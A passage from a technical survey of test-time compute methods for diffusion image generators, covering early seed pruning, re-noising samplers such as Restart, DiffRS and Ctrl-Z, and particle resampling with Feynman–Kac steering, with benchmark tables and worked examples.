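Guimarães and Perona simulated many schedules for the timing of the cuts, and the best did little or no better than the default. With a deterministic sampler, a seed always produces the same scores, so they could store the scores once and test each schedule without running the generator again.

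PSP works best for prompt alignment, which depends on coarse features that form early. Its HPSv2 score on SDXL was 0.294, behind 0.302 for rollover budget forcing, a search method that saves more of its computation for later steps. Guimarães and Perona attribute PSP's lower score to fine detail, which contributes to aesthetic quality and forms late.

### TTSnap: adapting the reward model to early estimates

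PSP uses a reward model trained on finished images. *TTSnap* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models often rank blurry early estimates in the wrong order, and fine-tunes the reward model before pruning with it.

Yu and colleagues generated eight images for each of 5,000 prompts with FLUX.1-dev and saved the decoded denoised estimate at each of the 20 steps. They then trained the reward model to predict, from an early estimate, the score that its original version gave the finished image. They started with the nearly clean estimates from step 15 and moved back one step at a time to step 1, saving a separate version of the model for each step. Training took two hours on four A100 GPUs per reward model.

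The training data come from the generator's own runs, which avoids the mismatch that Kim identified in evaluators trained on other images. But unlike a latent evaluator, the adapted model still needs the decoder each time it scores a sample.

Yu and colleagues compared three methods at budgets equal to about 5, 10 and 20 full samples. The table shows the ImageReward of the returned image. A single random image averages 0.905.

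| Method | About 5 | About 10 | About 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1.315 | 1.427 | 1.501 |
| Pruning with the original reward model | 1.348 | 1.454 | 1.525 |
| Pruning with the adapted model (TTSnap) | 1.386 | 1.504 | 1.566 |

TTSnap with a budget of 10 matched best-of-N with a budget of 20. Averaged over the whole range of budgets, its improvement in ImageReward was 14.6% larger than best-of-N's. With the original, unadapted reward model, pruning's improvement was only 3.3% larger. Yu and colleagues tuned the pruning steps separately for the two versions, so the original model did not have to use a schedule tuned for the adapted one.

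Adapting the reward models makes it worthwhile to prune earlier. With the original models, the best common schedule pruned at steps 7 and 13, keeping 60% and 70% of the samples respectively. With the adapted models, it pruned at steps 5, 7 and 12, keeping 40%, 50% and 60%.

For PickScore alone, the best schedule made three cuts, at steps 3, 7 and 12, keeping 40%, 40% and 50% of the remaining seeds. Not counting scoring, each starting seed uses on average 30% of the denoising steps of a full sample, so the sampler can try about three times as many seeds as best-of-N with the same compute. This schedule's improvement was 17.4% larger than best-of-N's, compared with 13.8% for a single cut and 16.3% for five. More cuts save denoising steps but require more scoring and create more chances to discard a good seed.

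Guimarães and Perona gained more from an unadapted reward model. On SD 3.5 Large, PSP's gain in ImageReward over a single sample was 15% larger than best-of-four's. The equivalent figure for unadapted pruning on FLUX, at a budget of about five, is 8%. The generators, prompts and schedules differ, so it isn't clear how much adaptation would add to PSP.

### Signals from inside the generator

Four other methods do without a reward model during sampling. They use numbers that the diffusion network already computes.

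CFG-Rejection, which Wang, Tang and Chang (2025) introduced in *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More*, uses the two predictions of classifier-free guidance. It adds up the squared length of their difference over the first τ steps:

A = Σ ‖ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)‖²

The sampler drops the seeds with the lowest totals. In a two-dimensional test distribution, samples with high totals lay in the dense regions, and those with totals near zero often belonged to the wrong class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between totals and quality is empirical. The difference between the predictions is proportional to the gradient of log p(c | z_t), so A measures how steeply the match with the prompt changes around the latent, not how good the match is.

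*Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026) introduces ABSS, a method that selects seeds by the network's attention to the prompt's core words and needs no training. A language model picks up to three core words that name the main subjects, such as "kitten" in a prompt about a kitten chasing a butterfly. ABSS then measures the attention from image locations to these words and keeps the seeds with the highest average. In one example, attention to "chasing" was too high for the worst seed, and the kitten's legs came out distorted. Scoring verbs or adjectives instead gave slightly worse images.

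In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to predict the finished image's ImageReward from early attention maps. Their starting point is that attention to an object's name is usually concentrated in one place when the object will appear, and scattered when the model will leave it out. They trained the network on images for 15,000 captions.

Like attention maps, hidden activations can also give an early signal. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guo, Wei and Jing, 2026) presents Probe-Select, a predictor that reads the activations of one block in the diffusion network. These activations show the layout of the image while the latent is still very noisy. Probe-Select learns to rank images by a reward model's scores and to match the activations to the prompt. It was trained on 500,000 images for each generator,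 although a predictor trained on one generator also worked well on others.

The next table gives a typical setting for each method. It lists compute in units of full samples, calculated from the formula, and the saving relative to finishing every seed.

| Method | Seeds kept | Point of rejection | Cost | Saving | Reported agreement with final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG-Rejection | 4 of 20 | Step 20 of 50 | 10.4 | 48% | No single figure; high totals go with dense regions |
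| ABSS | 3 of 10 | Step 10 of 50 | 4.4 | 56% | 68% overlap with the HPSv2 ranking |
| Diffusion Probe | 1 of 10 | Step 5 of 25 | 2.8 | 72% | Rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.76 with ImageReward |
| Probe-Select | 1 of 5 | 20% of steps | 1.8 | 64% | Rank correlation of 0.99 with ImageReward, 0.64 to 0.79 with HPSv2.1 |

These savings are relative to finishing every seed. Diffusion Probe still takes nearly three times as long as generating a single image, so the fair comparison is with best-of-N using the same amount of compute.

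CFG-Rejection needs more than the ten steps described as sufficient in its paper. On SD 1.5 with a guidance scale of 9, the GenEval score was 0.432 for random seeds, 0.446 with rejection at step 10 of 50, and 0.479 with rejection at step 20. The corresponding scores on DPG-Bench, which uses long and complex prompts, were 62.6, 62.7 and 65.3. Gains on SDXL were smaller. The signal takes almost no compute, but running 40% of the steps before rejecting a seed loses much of the saving from early rejection.

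ABSS checks seeds earlier in sampling and brings modest gains. Each returned image takes as much compute as 1.47 full samples. On the DrawBench prompts, average ImageReward rose from 1.037 to 1.134 on SD 3.5 Large and from 0.709 to 0.727 on FLUX.1, but hardly changed on Hunyuan-DiT. Moving the check later in sampling raised the scores further, so the early attention maps don't capture everything that determines quality.

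Diffusion Probe's high correlations may overstate its usefulness for early rejection, because they were measured across images from many different prompts. Cui and colleagues also chose the test images to cover a wide range of quality. A predictor can do well on such a test by recognising difficult prompts, which does not help a sampler choose between seeds for the same prompt. When the probe chose one of ten seeds on FLUX, ImageReward rose only from 1.02 to 1.06. In Yu and colleagues' tests on FLUX, best-of-N with a budget of about five gained 0.41. The two papers used different prompts, but best-of-three would probably gain several times as much as the probe for about the same computation.

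Guo and colleagues report much larger gains for Probe-Select. On FLUX.1-dev, choosing one of five seeds raised ImageReward from 0.92, the average over all five, to 1.79. This is hard to reconcile with their test on 1,000 captions, in which the best of ten seeds by early score reached about 1.36 and the best of 100 about 1.45. The smaller figures fit better with what Yu and colleagues gained by finishing every seed. Even a rise from 0.95 to 1.36, using the compute of 2.8 full samples, would probably be better than the gain from finishing three seeds and keeping the best.

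Probe-Select's correlation of 0.99 may also come partly from differences between prompts. Matching the activations to the prompt raised it from 0.66 to 0.99, as one would expect if the predictor had learned which prompts tend to score well. The signal still appears early in sampling. On SD 3.5 Large, the correlation was 0.29 after 5% of the steps, 0.78 after 10% and 0.99 after 20%, and it stayed there.

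Guo and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which decodes the denoised estimate and scores it with an ordinary evaluator. At 20% of the steps, its correlation for a BLIP-based alignment score was about 0.52, compared with 0.98 for Probe-Select. This supports Yu and colleagues' argument that rejecting seeds this early requires evaluators trained on early samples.

### When a good seed looks poor early

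Once the sampler drops a seed, it cannot recover that seed later. If the early score has a correlation of 0.75 with the final reward, then under the normal model used above it ranks two seeds in the wrong order 23% of the time. When that happens, the user receives the image from another seed, which may be nearly as good. On average, choosing one seed by this score keeps three quarters of the gain from a perfect ranking.

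Guimarães and Perona measure this loss as regret, the difference in reward between PSP with a budget of B and finishing all 2B seeds. Regret fell as they increased the budget. Only two of eight seeds reach the end when B = 4, but eight of 32 do when B = 16, so at least one of those eight is likely to be close to the best.

Keeping more seeds or rejecting them later reduces the risk but takes more computation. Yu and colleagues found that both changes improve the result quickly at first, then by less and less. More varied samples also help. In their main tests, they used NegToMe to make images for the same prompt differ more. Without it, the reward rose noticeably less as the budget grew, partly because similar images are harder to rank early.

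Rejecting seeds saves less compute when the quality being judged becomes visible late. DeepMind's evaluator, for example, had a useful signal about lettering only in the last third of denoising. A sampler that waits until then to cut four seeds to one uses as much denoising compute as three full samples, only a quarter less than finishing all four. If it rejects seeds earlier, it chooses by layout and leaves the lettering to chance.

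Early scores can also be biased in the same way for every seed. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet examples, images with low totals often show a small subject against a busy background, while those with high totals show it large and in the centre. Many of the low-scoring images are flawed, but for a prompt that asks for a distant lighthouse on a wide coast, CFG-Rejection might discard the seeds that fit. Drawing more seeds does not correct this bias, because the sampler rejects the new ones for the same reason.

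Rejection also doesn't replace a discarded seed, whereas a particle method would replace it with a copy of a better sample. And it discards latents that might need only a small correction. A sampler that checks each step with a discriminator can re-noise these latents and denoise them again.

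## Returning to a noisier state and denoising again

A sampler can try to repair a poor latent by adding noise to it and denoising it again. To return from time u to a noisier time t, it shrinks the latent and adds fresh Gaussian noise ε, which takes no run of the diffusion network:

z_t = (α_t / α_u) z_u + √(σ_t² − (α_t / α_u)² σ_u²) ε

With the flow-matching schedule, going back from u = 0.4 to t = 0.5 multiplies the latent by 0.83 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.37. Slightly more than half of the noise variance at t = 0.5 is new. Much of the layout survives, but the repeated steps can fill in different details. Going back further lets more of the image change, but the sampler has to repeat more steps.

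Errors build up during sampling because the network's predictions are slightly wrong and the steps have a finite size. The latent drifts away from the kind that the network learned to denoise, and an ODE sampler carries the errors into the finished image. Adding fresh noise and denoising again can remove some of these errors while keeping some of the progress, whereas rejecting the seed discards all of it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) traces corrective steps during sampling back to the earliest diffusion models.

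### Restart sampling

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes*, wanted to combine the strengths of ODE and SDE samplers. ODE samplers work well with few steps but soon stop improving as the number of steps grows. SDE samplers need many more steps but end up with better images, because the noise they add washes out earlier errors. Restart uses an ODE sampler for all the denoising and adds the noise separately, in large amounts:

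1. Run the ODE sampler from pure noise down to a low noise level s_min.
2. Add enough noise to return to a higher level s_max.
3. Run the ODE sampler from s_max down to s_min again.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 K times in all, then continue to the clean image.

Here s is the ratio σ_t/α_t. A typical interval for CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel images) runs from s = 0.06 to s = 0.30. On the flow-matching schedule, that is t = 0.06 to t = 0.23, near the end of sampling, when most of the error has already built up.

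Adding noise helps because a latent from the sampler and a nearby one from the correct distribution can then lead to the same noisy latent, from which the ODE sampler produces the same image. Gaussian noise turns each starting latent into a distribution of possible noisy latents, and the two distributions overlap. The overlap is 62% when the starting latents are one standard deviation of the added noise apart, and falls to 5% at four standard deviations.

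Xu and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on the error at s_min after K repeats:

W₁ ≤ B (1 − κ)^K TV + (K + 1) C (δ + a) (s_max − s_min)

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability would have to move to turn the sampler's distribution into the correct one. TV, the total variation distance, measures the error the sampler had already accumulated at s_max. B is the width of the region containing the latents, and κ is the guaranteed overlap. In the second term, δ is the step size, a is the network's error, and C is a constant.

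The first term shrinks exponentially with K, while the second grows linearly because each repeat adds new errors. If the old error starts at 1, each repeat removes a fifth of what remains, and each pass, including the first, adds 0.05, then the total falls from 1.05 without repeats to 0.61 after seven and rises to 1.06 after 20. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, and the best K was smaller for a stronger model.

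The bound doesn't predict how large the benefit will be. κ covers the worst case, in which two latents lie as far apart as the region allows. For images, that distance is many times the added noise, so the guaranteed overlap is practically zero.

In the tests, Restart did much better than this worst case. The table gives FID, with NFE in brackets, for an older diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and a stronger one on 64×64-pixel ImageNet.

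| Sampler | CIFAR-10, shorter run | CIFAR-10, longer run | ImageNet, shorter run | ImageNet, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE | 2.97 (35) | 2.90 (1,023) | 2.25 (127) | 2.24 (1,023) |
| SDE | 2.58 (127) | 2.35 (1,023) | 1.75 (127) | 1.40 (1,023) |
| Restart | 2.27 (75) | 2.11 (519) | 1.71 (99) | 1.39 (535) |

Xu and colleagues report that Restart was ten times as fast as the best SDE sampler on CIFAR-10 and twice as fast on ImageNet. Their best ImageNet result, an FID of 1.36 at 623 NFE, was a record in 2023 for the usual network design without further training. Restart helped less when the model was already good. On CIFAR-10 with the stronger EDM model, it lowered FID only from 1.97 to 1.90.

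Restart's settings must be chosen carefully. The ImageNet runs used several intervals, each with its own K, and Xu and colleagues chose the settings by hand from about five candidates per experiment. *Solving Diffusion Inverse Problems with Restart Posterior Sampling* (2025) simplifies the schedule by lowering the restart level a little each time. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds re-noising to the choices a sampler can learn, with a fixed NFE budget.

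Restart uses no evaluator and puts every sample through the same loop, regardless of quality. Later papers sometimes describe it otherwise. Papalampidi and colleagues, for example, attribute a discriminator to both Restart and Diffusion Rejection Sampling, but only the latter has one.

### Diffusion Rejection Sampling

*Diffusion Rejection Sampling* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiffRS, a method that determines separately for each sample when to return to a noisier state and how far back to go. DiffRS builds on rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution q using samples from another distribution p. Rejection sampling accepts each sample x with probability q(x) / (M p(x)), where the constant M is an upper bound on q/p. The accepted samples follow q exactly.

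DiffRS applies this to each denoising step. Let q describe real images and p generated ones, with q_t and p_t for the same images after adding noise. The sampler proposes a step from z_t to a less noisy z_u, drawn from p(z_u | z_t), and the goal is to draw from q(z_u | z_t) instead. By Bayes' rule,

q(z_u | z_t) = q(z_t | z_u) q_u(z_u) / q_t(z_t)

and the same formula holds for p. Adding noise works the same way for real and generated images, so q(z_t | z_u) = p(z_t | z_u), and these factors cancel when we divide one formula by the other. With L_t(z_t) = q_t(z_t) / p_t(z_t), the acceptance probability becomes

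A = L_u(z_u) / (M_u L_t(z_t))

As in discriminator guidance, a discriminator estimates this ratio. If d is the probability it assigns to the latent coming from a real image, the estimate is L = d / (1 − d). DiffRS needs the value of L but not its gradient.

Suppose the current latent has d = 0.5, so L_t = 1, and M_u = 1.2. A proposal with d = 0.6 has L_u = 1.5, which gives a value above 1, so the sampler always accepts it. A proposal with d = 0.3 has L_u = 0.43 and a 36% chance of being accepted. If the current latent also had d = 0.3, that chance would be 83%, because the test measures the change in realism from the current latent to the proposal, not the proposal's overall realism.

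After a rejection, the method works as follows:

1. Add one step's worth of fresh noise to the rejected latent, which returns it to time t.
2. Compute L_t for the new latent and accept it as a starting point with probability L_t / M̃_t, where M̃_t is a second constant.
3. If it fails, add another step's worth of noise and test again, until a latent passes or only noise remains.
4. Denoise from there, testing each step as before.

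A latent that still looks unrealistic after a little noise therefore tends to go back further.

The proof assumes that each denoising step is random, but the main CIFAR-10 results use a deterministic sampler, which maps each z_t to a single z_u. In this case, the new candidates come entirely from the added noise, and the acceptance formula is a heuristic.

### Choosing how much to reject

Rejection sampling needs a constant M at least as large as every possible ratio, and nobody can compute such a bound for images. Na and colleagues instead run the ordinary sampler 1,000 times, record L_u / L_t at every step, and set M_u to the γ-th percentile of these ratios, or to 1 if the percentile is lower. With γ = 75, about a quarter of ordinary steps have a ratio above M_u and pass automatically. A higher γ means a larger M_u and more rejections.

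In theory, γ should be 100. On CIFAR-10, the best value was much lower.

| γ | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 1.88 | 1.82 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| Average NFE | 41 | 44 | 49 | 56 | 62 | 74 | 91 |

Na and colleagues blame the discriminator's overconfidence. As training goes on, its probabilities move toward 0 and 1, which makes the estimated ratios too extreme, and a high percentile selects the most extreme ones. They tested this with a discriminator trained for five epochs instead of 60. Its results kept improving as γ rose, but its FID never matched the fully trained discriminator's best.

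M was largest around a noise level of 0.1, which lies inside the interval Xu and colleagues chose by hand for Restart. This agreement supports their choice, because the two teams used different methods.

The next table compares ways to use the same discriminator on CIFAR-10.

| Method | FID | Average NFE |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 2.01 | 35 |
| Reject only finished images | 3.73 | 295 |
| Go back one step after each rejection | 1.84 | 48 |
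| Go back to pure noise after each rejection | 1.72 | 138 |
| DiffRS | 1.59 | 64 |

Rejecting finished images is worse than not rejecting at all. Na and colleagues explain that the density ratio is hardest to estimate for clean images, because real and generated images differ most when they contain no noise. Restarting from pure noise improves the images but takes more than twice the NFE of DiffRS, which supports keeping part of the denoising already done.

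### DiffRS compared with Restart

Na and colleagues also compared DiffRS with other samplers on the same diffusion models. The table again gives FID with NFE in brackets.

| Sampler | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 64×64 |
|---|---|---|
| ODE | 2.03 (65) | 2.18 (511) |
| Restart | 1.93 (65) | 1.37 (623) |
| Discriminator guidance | 1.78 (35) | 1.38 (511) |
| DiffRS | 1.59 (64) | 1.26 (274) |

On ImageNet, DiffRS has the best FID with about half the NFE of the other methods. A run averaging 1,170 NFE scored 1.27, so more computation didn't improve FID further. On 256×256-pixel ImageNet, Na and colleagues lowered FID from 1.83 to 1.76 in the same sampling time by adding DiffRS to discriminator guidance.

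NFE doesn't include the discriminator's computation. At 63 NFE, generating 100 images took 46 seconds with the ODE sampler, 55 with DiffRS and 60 with discriminator guidance, which also has to compute a gradient. FID may also overstate the image quality of both methods that use the discriminator, because it compares images using features from a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and the discriminators for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also start from ImageNet classification features.

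The advantage over Restart largely disappears on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both teams generated images for 5,000 captions from MS-COCO, so their separate results are roughly comparable. The DDIM column shows Xu and colleagues' results for the ordinary ODE sampler.

| CFG scale | DDIM FID (100 NFE) | Restart FID (132 NFE) | DiffRS FID | DiffRS average NFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.08 | 13.16 | 13.46 | 167 |
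| 3 | 14.28 | 14.48 | 13.58 | 166 |
| 5 | 16.60 | 16.21 | 16.19 | 217 |
| 8 | 19.83 | 18.40 | 18.82 | 115 |

DiffRS is clearly better only at a scale of 3. Restart has a slightly lower FID at 2 and 8, and the two are equal at 5, although DiffRS uses much more computation. Each team sampled its own captions, so FID differences of a few tenths mean little. Still, much of the benefit on this model seems to come from re-noising itself rather than from choosing which samples to re-noise. The discriminator was also probably weaker here, because Na and colleagues trained it without pretrained features on only 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images.

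### Ctrl-Z: going back when the reward stalls

A discriminator can make images more realistic, but it doesn't check whether they match the prompt. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-Z Sampling*, replace it with a reward model, usually ImageReward, applied to the decoded denoised estimate. They describe sampling as a climb toward higher reward that can get stuck on a local peak, such as a plausible image with the wrong layout. With their default settings, each of the first 40 of 50 steps works like this:

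1. Take an ordinary denoising step and score the denoised estimate.
2. If the score is at least as high as the last accepted score, continue.
3. Otherwise, make four copies of the current latent, add one step's worth of different noise to each, denoise them and score the results.
4. If the best copy reaches the last accepted score, continue from it.
5. If not, repeat the search from two steps back, then from three. If that fails too, continue with the best latent found so far, which may be the original one.

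Denoised estimates usually become sharper from step to step, so their scores tend to rise even without steering. A score that fails to rise can therefore be a sign of trouble, but it can also mean that an early estimate already scored well and left little room for improvement. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler searches unnecessarily in that case.

They compared Ctrl-Z with three other samplers on Stable Diffusion 2.1. "Resampling" adds noise and denoises again without an evaluator. "Search over paths" goes back a fixed distance at each step, tries four re-noised copies, and keeps the one with the highest ImageReward. The scores are for the DrawBench prompts, and compute is relative to ordinary sampling.

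| Method | Compute | ImageReward | HPSv2 (×100) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 0.046 | 24.90 | 21.39 |
| Resampling | 2 | 0.205 | 25.49 | 21.52 |
| Search over paths | 9 | 1.008 | 26.72 | 21.89 |
| Ctrl-Z | 7.72 | 1.025 | 26.73 | 21.84 |

Ctrl-Z matches search over paths with about 14% less computation. Its lead is clearer when prompts specify where objects should be. It scored 19.3 on the spatial part of T2I-CompBench, a test of complex prompts, compared with 17.0 for search over paths and 13.8 for ordinary sampling. This fits the idea that changing a layout requires going back further. The comparison leaves out best-of-eight, a much simpler method that would take about the same computation.

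The stall test itself helps only modestly. Starting a search at random with a probability of 50% per step used almost the same computation as using the test, 7.81 times that of ordinary sampling, and reached an ImageReward of 0.906. Searching at every step reached 1.174 but used 16.72 times the computation of ordinary sampling. With three copies and a maximum of two steps back, searching at every step reached 1.049 and used 9.46 times the computation.

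Searching in the late steps mostly raises the score that the sampler uses for steering. When Mao and colleagues extended the search from the first 40 steps to all 50, ImageReward rose from 1.138 to 1.286 on real users' prompts from Pick-a-Pic, but HPSv2 fell slightly, from 27.34 to 27.29. The longer search took a third more computation.

### Noise trajectory search

An SDE sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so it can search for noise that leads to a better image. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) does this by retrying the current step until the result is satisfactory, without returning to a noisier state to repair earlier steps.

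At each step, the ε-greedy search starts from a random noise vector and makes four candidates. Each candidate has a 40% chance of being a new random draw and is otherwise a small change to the current vector. The sampler tries the step with each candidate, scores the resulting denoised estimates and keeps the best candidate as the new starting point. After 20 rounds, it takes the step with the noise it has found.

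On 64×64-pixel ImageNet, with a classifier's probability for the intended class as the reward, ε-greedy search raised the average score from 0.378 to 0.989. Best-of-four reached 0.546. A search that made only small changes reached 0.626 with the same computation as ε-greedy search, so much of the gain depends on the new draws. Monte Carlo tree search, which completes sampling runs to evaluate a choice, reached 0.967 with 2.7 times as much computation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ε-greedy search raised the CLIP score from 0.246 to 0.297, compared with 0.267 for best-of-four.

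These results show how well the search raises the score it uses. Ramesh and Mardani report no held-out metric, average over only 36 images per method on ImageNet, and don't test best-of-80, the fair comparison for equal computation. Because the search scores each step separately, it can choose noise that is best for one step but leads to a worse image later, so adding more candidates sometimes lowered the final reward. When the changes were too large, the search for bright images sometimes produced a plain white picture.

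### Why the cost varies from sample to sample

Restart has a fixed cost. The ODE sampler in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests uses two evaluations per step, except for the last one. With N main steps and R noise levels in the loop, a single restart interval takes

NFE = 2N − 1 + 2K(R − 1)

For N = 18, R = 3 and K = 10, this is 35 + 40 = 75. Noise trajectory search also uses a fixed number of evaluations, equal to the number of steps times candidates times rounds. With 18 steps, four candidates and 20 rounds, this gives 1,440 evaluations, 80 times as many as without the search. Ramesh and Mardani also list 1,440 for Stable Diffusion, but they used 50 steps there, so their formula gives 4,000. They could cut the number of evaluations by more than half, with little change in reward, by searching thoroughly only at intermediate noise levels.

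The amount of computation DiffRS needs depends on chance and on the sample. Suppose a run has 18 steps, each attempt has a 20% chance of rejection, and each rejection leaves the sampler one step further back. An average run then takes 30 attempts, with a standard deviation of about 7. With a 30% chance of rejection, it takes 45 attempts, with a standard deviation of 15. The average rises faster than the rejection rate because the repeated steps can fail too, which helps explain why NFE rises so steeply at high values of γ.

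The number of denoising steps varies more for Ctrl-Z, from the ordinary 50 for a sample that never stalls to nearly 1,500 for one that stalls every time and never recovers. Trying four copies from one step back takes eight steps, because each copy also repeats the current step. If the sampler then has to try two and three steps back, the search takes 36 steps in all, plus decoding and scoring 12 images.

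| Method and model | Ordinary NFE | NFE with retries | Same for every sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, CIFAR-10 | 35 | 75 | Yes |
| DiffRS, CIFAR-10 | 35 | 64 on average | No |
| Restart, SD 1.5 | 100 | 132 | Yes |
| DiffRS, SD 1.5 | 100 | 115 to 217 on average, depending on the CFG scale | No |
| Ctrl-Z, SD 2.1 | 100 | 772 on average, from 100 to nearly 3,000 | No |
| Noise trajectory search, ImageNet | 18 | 1,440 | Yes |

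The choice of reward model also affects how much computation Ctrl-Z uses. With the same settings, it used 3.4 times as much as ordinary sampling when the reward model was HPSv2, 7.7 times as much with ImageReward and 11.8 times as much with a CLIP score. The sampler searches whenever the score fails to rise, so a score that fluctuates from step to step sets off more searches than one that rises steadily.

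The amount of computation varies between images, which makes it harder to manage than it appears from the averages. When one chip generates several images together, those that finish early have to wait for the slowest or be replaced by new ones. For their best CIFAR-10 result, Na and colleagues limited each attempt at an image to 105 evaluations, three times the ordinary number. A sample that reaches this limit starts again from new noise, so the rule keeps the sampler from repeating steps indefinitely within one attempt but doesn't limit the total time.

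## Resampling a set of particles with potentials

Particle methods denoise k samples, called particles, together and score all of them at intervals. Each time, they draw a new set of k in which high-scoring particles tend to appear several times and low-scoring ones not at all, so the remaining computation goes to the promising samples. With an SDE sampler, the copies then diverge. Statisticians call this scheme sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) and used it long before diffusion models existed.

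Like selection among seeds, resampling needs no gradient from the reward, so the reward can come from a physics simulation that scores how well a drug molecule docks with a protein, an example Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*. Resampling also works on discrete diffusion models, which generate sequences of symbols such as words or DNA bases. *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain* (2026) points out that gradients are ill-defined in discrete spaces, while best-of-N and SMC still apply. *Value-Informed Schedule Trimming for Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo Guidance in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) develops a faster version of SMC for these models.

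Particle methods are also guaranteed to converge to the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, which ordinary gradient guidance is not. The simplest such method is importance sampling, which generates k complete samples and then picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr). But Wu, Trippe and colleagues note in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023) that the number of particles it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the model. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, this divergence is λ²s²/2. With λ = 10 and s = 0.5, roughly the spread of ImageReward scores on the older Stable Diffusion models, the divergence is 12.5, and e^12.5 is about 270,000. Resampling during generation replaces this one large selection with several smaller ones.

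### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues' method, Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, takes its name from a formula that expresses the solutions of certain differential equations as averages over weighted random paths. It starts k particles from different seeds and repeats four operations:

1. Propose: denoise every particle to the next resampling point.
2. Score: compute an intermediate reward r_j for each particle, where j counts the resampling points.
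3. Weight: turn the rewards into potentials G_j.
4. Resample: draw k particles with replacement, each with probability proportional to its potential, and continue from these copies.

At the last point, J, the images are finished and r_J is the true reward r(x). The potentials along each path must satisfy

G₁ × G₂ × … × G_J = exp(λ r(x))

SMC weights each path from noise to image by its probability under the model times the product of its potentials. When that product equals exp(λ r(x)) for every path ending at image x, summing over those paths gives p(x) exp(λ r(x)), the reward-tilted distribution.

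Many potentials satisfy the condition. Singhal and colleagues compare three:

- The difference potential is exp(λ(r_j − r_{j−1})), with r₀ = 0. It favours particles whose reward has risen since the last resampling.
- The max potential is exp(λ max(r₁, …, r_j)), which favours particles that have reached the highest reward so far.
- The sum potential is exp(λ(r₁ + … + r_j)), which favours particles with the highest accumulated reward.

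For the max and sum potentials, the last potential is exp(λ r(x)) divided by the product of the earlier ones. Suppose λ = 10 and a particle has intermediate scores of 0.2 and 0.7 and a final reward of 1.0. Its potentials are shown below, and the potentials in each row multiply to e¹⁰.

| Potential | First resampling | Second resampling | Finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | e² | e⁵ | e³ |
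| Max | e² | e⁷ | e¹ |
| Sum | e² | e⁹ | e⁻¹ |

Latents change little from one step to the next, so resampling after every step is unnecessary. In the text-to-image tests, Singhal and colleagues resample only after every 20th of the 100 steps and set the potential to 1 at the others. Resampling less often saves decoding and scoring, and it gives the copies time to diverge before the next selection.

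The intermediate reward can be computed in three ways. Applying an ordinary reward model to the denoised estimate takes the least compute. A more accurate method completes each particle N times, scores the results, and takes the logarithm of the average of exp(r). The sampler can also take the logarithm of the output of a network trained on noisy data to predict exp(r). A perfect network would give the soft value at λ = 1.

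The guarantee holds for any of these choices, even an inaccurate one, because the last potential corrects for the earlier ones. But a poor intermediate reward removes particles that would have turned out well, so the sampler needs many more particles before the guarantee is useful.

### One resampling step in numbers

At the first resampling, all three potentials equal exp(λr₁). Suppose four particles have intermediate rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 at this step. With λ = 10, their weights relative to the best particle's are e⁻⁸, e⁻⁵, e⁻¹ and 1.

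| Intermediate reward | Share of the weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 26.8% | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 72.7% | 2.91 |

There is a 98% chance that both of the weaker particles disappear. With four independent draws, the particle at 0.9 has a 29% chance of disappearing, although it scores almost as well as the best one.

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the weight is spread. If w_i are the shares, then

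ESS = 1 / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size is 4 when the four particles have equal weights and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is 1.7, so this set represents the target distribution about as well as 1.7 equally weighted particles would.

Many SMC samplers resample only when the ESS falls below half the number of particles, and otherwise carry the weights forward to the next step. A sampler using this rule would resample in the example, because the ESS of 1.7 is less than 2. Singhal and colleagues print the reverse rule in their appendix, where the sampler skips resampling if the ESS is below k/2. That would preserve variety, but it would also prevent selection when the particles differ most.

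In *VASR*, Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) completed each of 40 half-finished Stable Diffusion 1.5 particles ten times with different noise. A given particle's final ImageReward had a standard deviation of about 0.14 to 0.20 across its ten completions. The gap of 0.1 between the two best particles in the example is smaller than this standard deviation, yet it gives one of them 2.7 times the weight of the other.

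### A small lead over best-of-four

For the main image tests, Singhal and colleagues used four particles and the max potential, and applied ImageReward to the denoised estimate. They returned the particle with the highest reward, so the output tends to have a higher reward than a random draw from the tilted distribution. Best-of-four is the natural comparison because it runs the diffusion network the same number of times.

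| Model | GenEval, one sample | GenEval, best-of-four | GenEval, FK | ImageReward, one sample | ImageReward, best-of-four | ImageReward, FK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.234 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| SD 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.187 | 0.737 | 0.898 |
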